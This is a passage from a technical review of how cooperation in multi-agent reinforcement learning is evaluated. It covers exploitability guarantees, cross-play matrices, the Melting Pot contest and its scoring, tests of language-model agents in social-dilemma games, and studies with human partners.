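At this limit, the probability grows by a factor of about $\Phi = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1+\sqrt{1+4C}\bigr)$ per round until it reaches 1. Starting from $\epsilon$, it takes about $\log(1/\epsilon)/\log\Phi$ rounds to get there. With $C = 1$, full cooperation takes about ten rounds if $\epsilon$ is 0.01, and about 15 if it is 0.001. Cutting the risk by a factor of ten therefore delays full cooperation by about five rounds, which matters little in a game of 1,000 rounds.

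A partner that returns cooperation slowly, or not at all, breaks the assumption behind this calculation. The $\epsilon$-safe player is still protected, but it doesn't get the large gains.

Roman and colleagues turned the idea into an algorithm, ARCTIC, and tested trained agents in 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt. They scaled the payoffs so that, over the whole game, mutual defection gives 25 points and mutual cooperation gives 75 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 100 in Stag Hunt. The "trusting" agent learned to expect its partner to reward cooperation.

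| Agent | Prisoner's Dilemma: with itself | Prisoner's Dilemma: with a defector | Stag Hunt: with itself | Stag Hunt: with a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish learner | 25.0 | 25.0 | 99.5 | 0.1 |
| Trusting | 55.2 | 9.9 | 98.7 | 0.3 |
| ARCTIC, initial budget 0 | 34.1 | 24.8 | 27.0 | 24.9 |
| ARCTIC, initial budget 1 | 45.4 | 24.6 | 73.4 | 24.6 |

An initial budget of 1 equals the full range of payoffs in a single round. With this budget, ARCTIC scored about 0.2 points lower against a defector in each game than when it started at zero. When ARCTIC played itself, the larger budget added 11 points in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 46 in Stag Hunt. This supports the claim that a small risk can bring a large gain, although ARCTIC still fell well short of full cooperation with itself.

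The defector in these tests was not trained to exploit a frozen ARCTIC agent. Roman and colleagues also note that their guarantee doesn't protect against a partner that, like an extorter, keeps most of the benefit while leaving the agent just above its guaranteed value. In the earlier example, the extorter's partner gets 3/7 per round, which is above the 0 it could guarantee itself but well below the 1 it would get from mutual cooperation.

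### What can "unexploitable" mean?

Calling a policy unexploitable could mean that no partner can push the policy's return below a certain level. A constant defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma meets this standard, and so can an agent that gives in to extortion. It could also mean that no partner can earn more than it would have earned by cooperating. This is closer to what people usually want from a reciprocal agent, but even tit-for-tat fails this standard when the partner knows which round is the last.

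Exploiter training can support a statement about the partners tested, such as "five exploiters trained with each of two algorithms gained at most 1% over mutual cooperation, and the agent lost at most 2%". It can't establish that no possible partner would gain more or cause the agent a larger loss. A paper reporting such a result should give the training budget and the baselines for both the gain and the loss. If it also claims that the agent is guaranteed a minimum return, it needs a proof or an exact calculation, because the exploiter that minimises the agent's return may differ from the one that maximises its own.

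The statement should also include the kind of game. The experiments on extortion and ARCTIC used repeated matrix games, where defecting takes no skill. Trust-and-Split adds conversation and private information, but has no map. In a spatial game, an exploiter may fail because it can't aim, reach an apple in time or recognise when its partner is vulnerable.

Retaliation can also be less useful in games played on a map. In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, an agent that switched between cooperation and defection led a PPO learner to cooperate almost fully in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt. In CleanUp-Lite, a two-player version of Cleanup on a 4 × 5 grid, the PPO learner cleaned somewhat more when its partner could retaliate. But total reward averaged 16, against 18 when the partner always used its cooperative policy and 14 when two PPO learners played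 each other. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Firing at a partner stops it from cleaning for a while, so the punishment can hurt both players.

Duque and colleagues tested Advantage Alignment in the Melting Pot version of Harvest, with five copies of the trained agent and two partners that overharvest. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and a baseline exploiter scores 1, the best agent from ten training runs averaged 1.63, while no other method scored above 0.94. A typical run may do worse. The score counts only the five copies' returns, so it shows that they did well alongside overharvesters, but not whether the overharvesters would have earned more by holding back. The two partners also weren't trained against the frozen agents, and a partner that was might find a weakness that these two missed.

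## Does the cooperation carry over to unfamiliar partners?

Cooperation can break down even when neither partner tries to exploit the other. Suppose two agents in two-player Cleanup have learned to take turns, with player 1 cleaning first while player 2 eats. In a separate training run, another pair has learned the opposite order. If player 1 from the first run meets player 2 from the second, both go to the river at the same time and later leave it at the same time. Each does a fair share of the cleaning, but waste builds up whenever both are eating.

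*ConventionPlay* (2026) calls such a shared habit a *convention*, meaning a feature of two agents' joint behaviour that is all they need to know to coordinate. Speaking English and speaking French are two different conventions. Some conventions yield higher rewards than others, and an adaptive agent may be able to follow several.

An agent that always trains with the same partners loses no reward by relying on their habits. *Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and Planning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces HOP, an agent that infers what its partners are hunting. HOP had trained with copies of itself that mostly hunted stags, so it initially expected strangers to do the same. This lowered its reward among hare hunters until it had watched them for long enough. Du and colleagues consider exposing agents to sufficiently varied partners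 during training a core challenge in preparing them for strangers.

### Cross-play

*Cross-play* pairs agents from separate training runs, while *self-play* pairs agents from the same run. The analyst puts the results in a matrix, with player 1's policy from each run in the rows and player 2's in the columns. Suppose runs A and B in the Cleanup example learned one order of turns and run C learned the other, and both players in a pairing earn the same:

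| | Player 2 from A | Player 2 from B | Player 2 from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 from A | 30 | 30 | 12 |
| Player 1 from B | 30 | 30 | 12 |
| Player 1 from C | 12 | 12 | 30 |

The self-play results on the diagonal average 30. The other cells average 18, and they show that A and B are compatible with each other but not with C. An analyst who had trained only A and B would have missed the problem. If each run is equally likely to settle on either order, two runs agree half the time, but five runs all agree only one time in 16.

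*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) summarises each pair of runs in a similarity score. If $J(i,j)$ is the return when player 1 comes from run $i$ and player 2 from run $j$, the score is

$$s(i,j) = \frac{J(i,j) + J(j,i)}{J(i,i) + J(j,j)}$$

A and B score 1, and A and C score 0.4. This score works when the players share one reward, but it can mislead in a social dilemma. Take the Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and T = 4, and let $J$ be the two players' total. A cooperator and a defector total 4 in either order, two cooperators total 6 and two defectors total 2, so the score is (4 + 4)/(6 + 2) = 1. The cooperator and the defector count as perfectly compatible, although the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0.

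For a social dilemma, each cell of the cross-play matrix should hold both players' returns. If both earn less than in self-play, their conventions may be incompatible, or one of them may be in a situation it never met in training. If one earns more and the other less, exploitation is more likely. Equal results in self-play and cross-play don't establish cooperation, since defectors from separate runs usually earn as little together as defectors from the same run.

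Agents trained separately can still develop compatible habits. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) tested all 25 pairings of five separately trained driving agents, and the agents did about as well with each other as with copies of themselves. All five came from the same training method, however, so the result is little evidence of how they would do with agents trained differently. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) compared different learning methods in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The paper's own agent averaged between −1.03 and −1.06 with each of five kinds of partner, including its own kind.

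### The Melting Pot protocol

With many players, full cross-play becomes expensive, and agents from the same method may all lack the behaviour that would cause trouble. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, took a different approach and built a fixed set of strangers. Researchers train their agents on a game however they like. In the test, these *focal* agents share the game with *background* bots they have never met, and they can't retrain. The primary score is the focal agents' average return:

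$$\bar{R} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\, \mathbb{E}[R_i]$$

Here $R_i$ is player $i$'s total reward, $c_i$ is 1 for a focal player and 0 for a bot, and $m$ is the number of focal players.

In *resident* scenarios, focal agents are the majority, and the test is whether they keep cooperating when a few unfamiliar bots are present. In *visitor* scenarios, they are the minority and may have to fit in with the bots' conventions. Leibo and colleagues compare these two cases to those facing a maker of self-driving cars that doesn't know whether its cars will be rare or common on the road. In *universalisation* scenarios, every player is a copy of one focal policy, so there are no bots.

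The designers train the bots by rewarding particular events, then use short programs to combine the resulting behaviours. One Cleanup bot, for example, cleans only if others are cleaning.

The protocol is designed to penalise a fixed division of labour by drawing the focal players independently from the trained group. Suppose two of five agents do all the cleaning, roughly as in some groups Hughes and colleagues trained. Five independent draws from that group contain no cleaner about 8% of the time. A universalisation test with one of the three agents that don't clean never has a cleaner.

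The original experiments trained agents on 21 games using three learning methods. Each method had a version that learned from individual reward and, except in zero-sum games, a "prosocial" version that learned from shared reward. In Stag Hunt, two of the prosocial methods did about as well as their selfish counterparts in self-play, but with unfamiliar partners their scores were closer to those of random play. They had learned only to cooperate, and defectors exploited them. In Cleanup, only prosocial agents did significantly better than random.

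Prosocial agents scored lower overall, yet the bots generally earned more in their company. A ranking based on focal returns ignores that benefit.

### What the contest rewarded

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports on a 2023 competition that used four of the games. In the final, 23 teams faced 51 held-out scenarios, with 80 episodes each. Eight teams beat the best earlier baseline. Teams had already received scores on 12 of the 51 scenarios and could adjust their agents in response, so the scenarios were not entirely new to them.

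The winning entry was a set of hand-written programs, one for each game. In a game about claiming territory, its agents began with a fixed sequence of turns and shots, and treated neighbours as outsiders if they didn't do the same. One recording from the contest shows two focal agents permanently removing the only bot and then sharing the territory.

In Cleanup, some focal agents lined up to recognise one another. They then started cleaning to prompt a reciprocating bot to clean, and went off to eat apples. Trivedi and colleagues found that teams whose focal agents earned high returns often left the bots with low returns, especially when those teams used hand-written rules.

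Free-riding can also raise a player's score without any such tricks. In a snowdrift game that Huang and colleagues used, all four players gain 6 points when a drift is cleared, and whoever clears it loses 4, split evenly if several players help. With six drifts and the work shared equally, each player gets 30. If one player leaves the work to the other three, the free-rider gets 36 and the others get 28 each. A visitor test with cooperative partners therefore gives a free-rider a higher score than a cooperator.

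Their results depend heavily on the choice of partners. One agent of each kind played with three strangers for 2,400 steps and was scored on the last 600. It could keep learning during play if its method allowed. In the table, a score of 0 is the lowest result among the comparison methods and random play, and 1 is a reference for very good play. In the stag hunt, cooperators go for the stag and defectors go for hares.

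| Tested agent | Stag hunt: with cooperators | Stag hunt: with defectors | Snowdrift: with cooperators | Snowdrift: with defectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish learner (A3C) | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Prosocial A3C | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| HOP | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

In the stag hunt, the selfish learner scored the highest of the three with defectors and the lowest with cooperators. In the snowdrift game, the prosocial agent was second to HOP in self-play but scored the lowest of all with cooperators, when it could have left the work to them.

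An agent can also earn a high return with every partner while behaving differently towards them. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), agents that take account of how their partners learn cooperated with each other in a small two-player version of Cleanup. When paired with ordinary learners, they got those partners to do most of the cleaning. An analyst has to check the partner's return, or which agent cleaned, to distinguish these outcomes.

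Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, reanalysed the contest by separating seven demands that a scenario might make, such as reciprocity or following conventions. Their model predicts an entry's score in scenario $i$ as

$$\Lambda_i = \prod_{j=1}^{7} \lambda_{ij}, \qquad \lambda_{ij} = \begin{cases} \theta_j & \text{if scenario } i \text{ makes demand } j \\ \rho & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

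Here $\theta_j$ is the entry's estimated ability to meet demand $j$, and $\rho$ reflects how well it performs where a demand is absent. The leading entries had higher values of $\rho$, while some lower-ranked entries had higher ability estimates for reciprocity and following conventions. The leaders may therefore have gained much of their advantage where cooperation wasn't needed.

These abilities are estimated from focal returns, not from observed behaviour, so an entry that tricked reciprocating bots into cleaning could receive a high estimate for reciprocity.

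### Language models among strangers

The contest's successor used language models and text-based games, including haggling and a labour dispute. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) describes how the organisers tried to prevent free-riding by choosing scenarios in which an agent does well only by finding mutual gains. Teams wrote the code around the language model but didn't choose the model, so nobody could win by paying for a stronger one. After resident and visitor tests, the top five agents played each other. Some agents did moderately well at negotiation but struggled to persuade others or enforce norms.

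The hidden rules in *OpenSocialJax* make the environment unfamiliar as well. Guo and colleagues draw new rules for each episode and keep them fixed for its five trials of up to 400 steps, so agents have to discover the rules but not adapt to changes within an episode. In OpenCleanup, an agent makes a cleaning tool by picking up two of four basic tools in order, and only seven of the 16 ordered pairs do anything. In OpenHarvest, the reward for an apple depends on its colour and ripeness.

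Eight language models first played in teams of five copies. Most knew a similar share of the OpenHarvest rewards by the end, but they differed in how well they used this knowledge:

| Model | Rewards known | Apples eaten at the most valuable stage | Return per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 76% | 72% | 13.5 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 78% | 52% | 10.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72% | 46% | 9.3 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 63% | 42% | 8.9 |
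| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 76% | 37% | 8.9 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 73% | 37% | 8.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 69% | 37% | 8.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 71% | 35% | 8.3 |

In OpenCleanup, experience helped every model get started sooner. For example, teams of Claude Opus 5.5 ate their first apple at step 157 in the first trial, but at step 47 on average in later trials.

Guo and colleagues then put five different models in one team. In OpenCleanup, Claude Opus 5.5 did a growing share of the cleaning, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B almost stopped. The mixed team collected more apples than any same-model team except that of Claude Opus 5.5, but Claude Opus 5.5 itself earned far less than it had among copies. Its cooperation carried over to the new partners, which free-rode on it.

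In OpenHarvest, Claude Opus 5.5 stopped sparing apples and lost its lead. After one trial, it noted, "Apples held back mostly go to others". The mixed team stripped the orchard about as fast as the weaker models' own teams did. The difference between the games fits their Schelling diagrams, which showed fear in OpenHarvest but not in OpenCleanup.

Unfamiliar partners can't fully explain the loss of restraint, because most copies of Claude Opus 5.5 had also concluded from their third trial onwards that holding back wasn't worthwhile. The mixed-team result comes from one combination of models and three episodes per game. Replacing one copy at a time would show which partners contributed to the loss.

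The same-model teams faced the same maps and rules as the mixed team, so the comparison separates the effect of new partners from that of a new environment. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) trains agents on five Melting Pot games and tests them on a sixth. A low score in such a test could come from the unfamiliar game, the unfamiliar partners or both.

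### Human partners

Bots are poor substitutes for human partners, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that none of their test partners models human behaviour adequately. A person may change approach between episodes, as players did in the human Cleanup study, or may be slow to recognise an agent's signals.

*Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022) had people play Coins with trained agents in three studies. Each session involved one person and four agents, with two players per game and 300 steps per episode. Because the same person meets several agents, researchers can compare the agents without mistaking differences between people for differences between policies. Warmth and competence are people's impressions of an agent, which its return doesn't measure. A person who finds an agent cold or incompetent may stop cooperating with it, so a test with human partners should record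 their impressions as well as both players' rewards.

### Plausible partners and the worst partner

An exploiter test searches for a partner that does well at the agent's expense, while a transfer test measures how well the agent does with partners it might plausibly meet. The two tests can give very different results in the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose nine out of ten strangers play tit-for-tat and the tenth always defects. The last two columns assume a perfect exploiter.

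| Tested policy | Average return with the strangers | Exploiter's return | Tested policy's return against the exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 27.0 | 40 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 27.9 | 31 | 27 |
| Always defect | 12.7 | 10 | 10 |

The transfer test barely distinguishes unconditional cooperation from tit-for-tat, because only one stranger in ten takes advantage of a partner who always cooperates. Play against the exploiter shows the difference at once. But the exploiter earns no more than the mutual defection payoff against the constant defector, and only the transfer test shows how much the defector loses by never cooperating with partners who would have reciprocated.

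The transfer result also depends on the mix of strangers. If nine always defected and one played tit-for-tat, the averages would be 3.0, 11.1 and 10.3, and constant defection would score almost as well as tit-for-tat. A paper should therefore report the returns with each kind of partner alongside the average, and explain the choice of mix.
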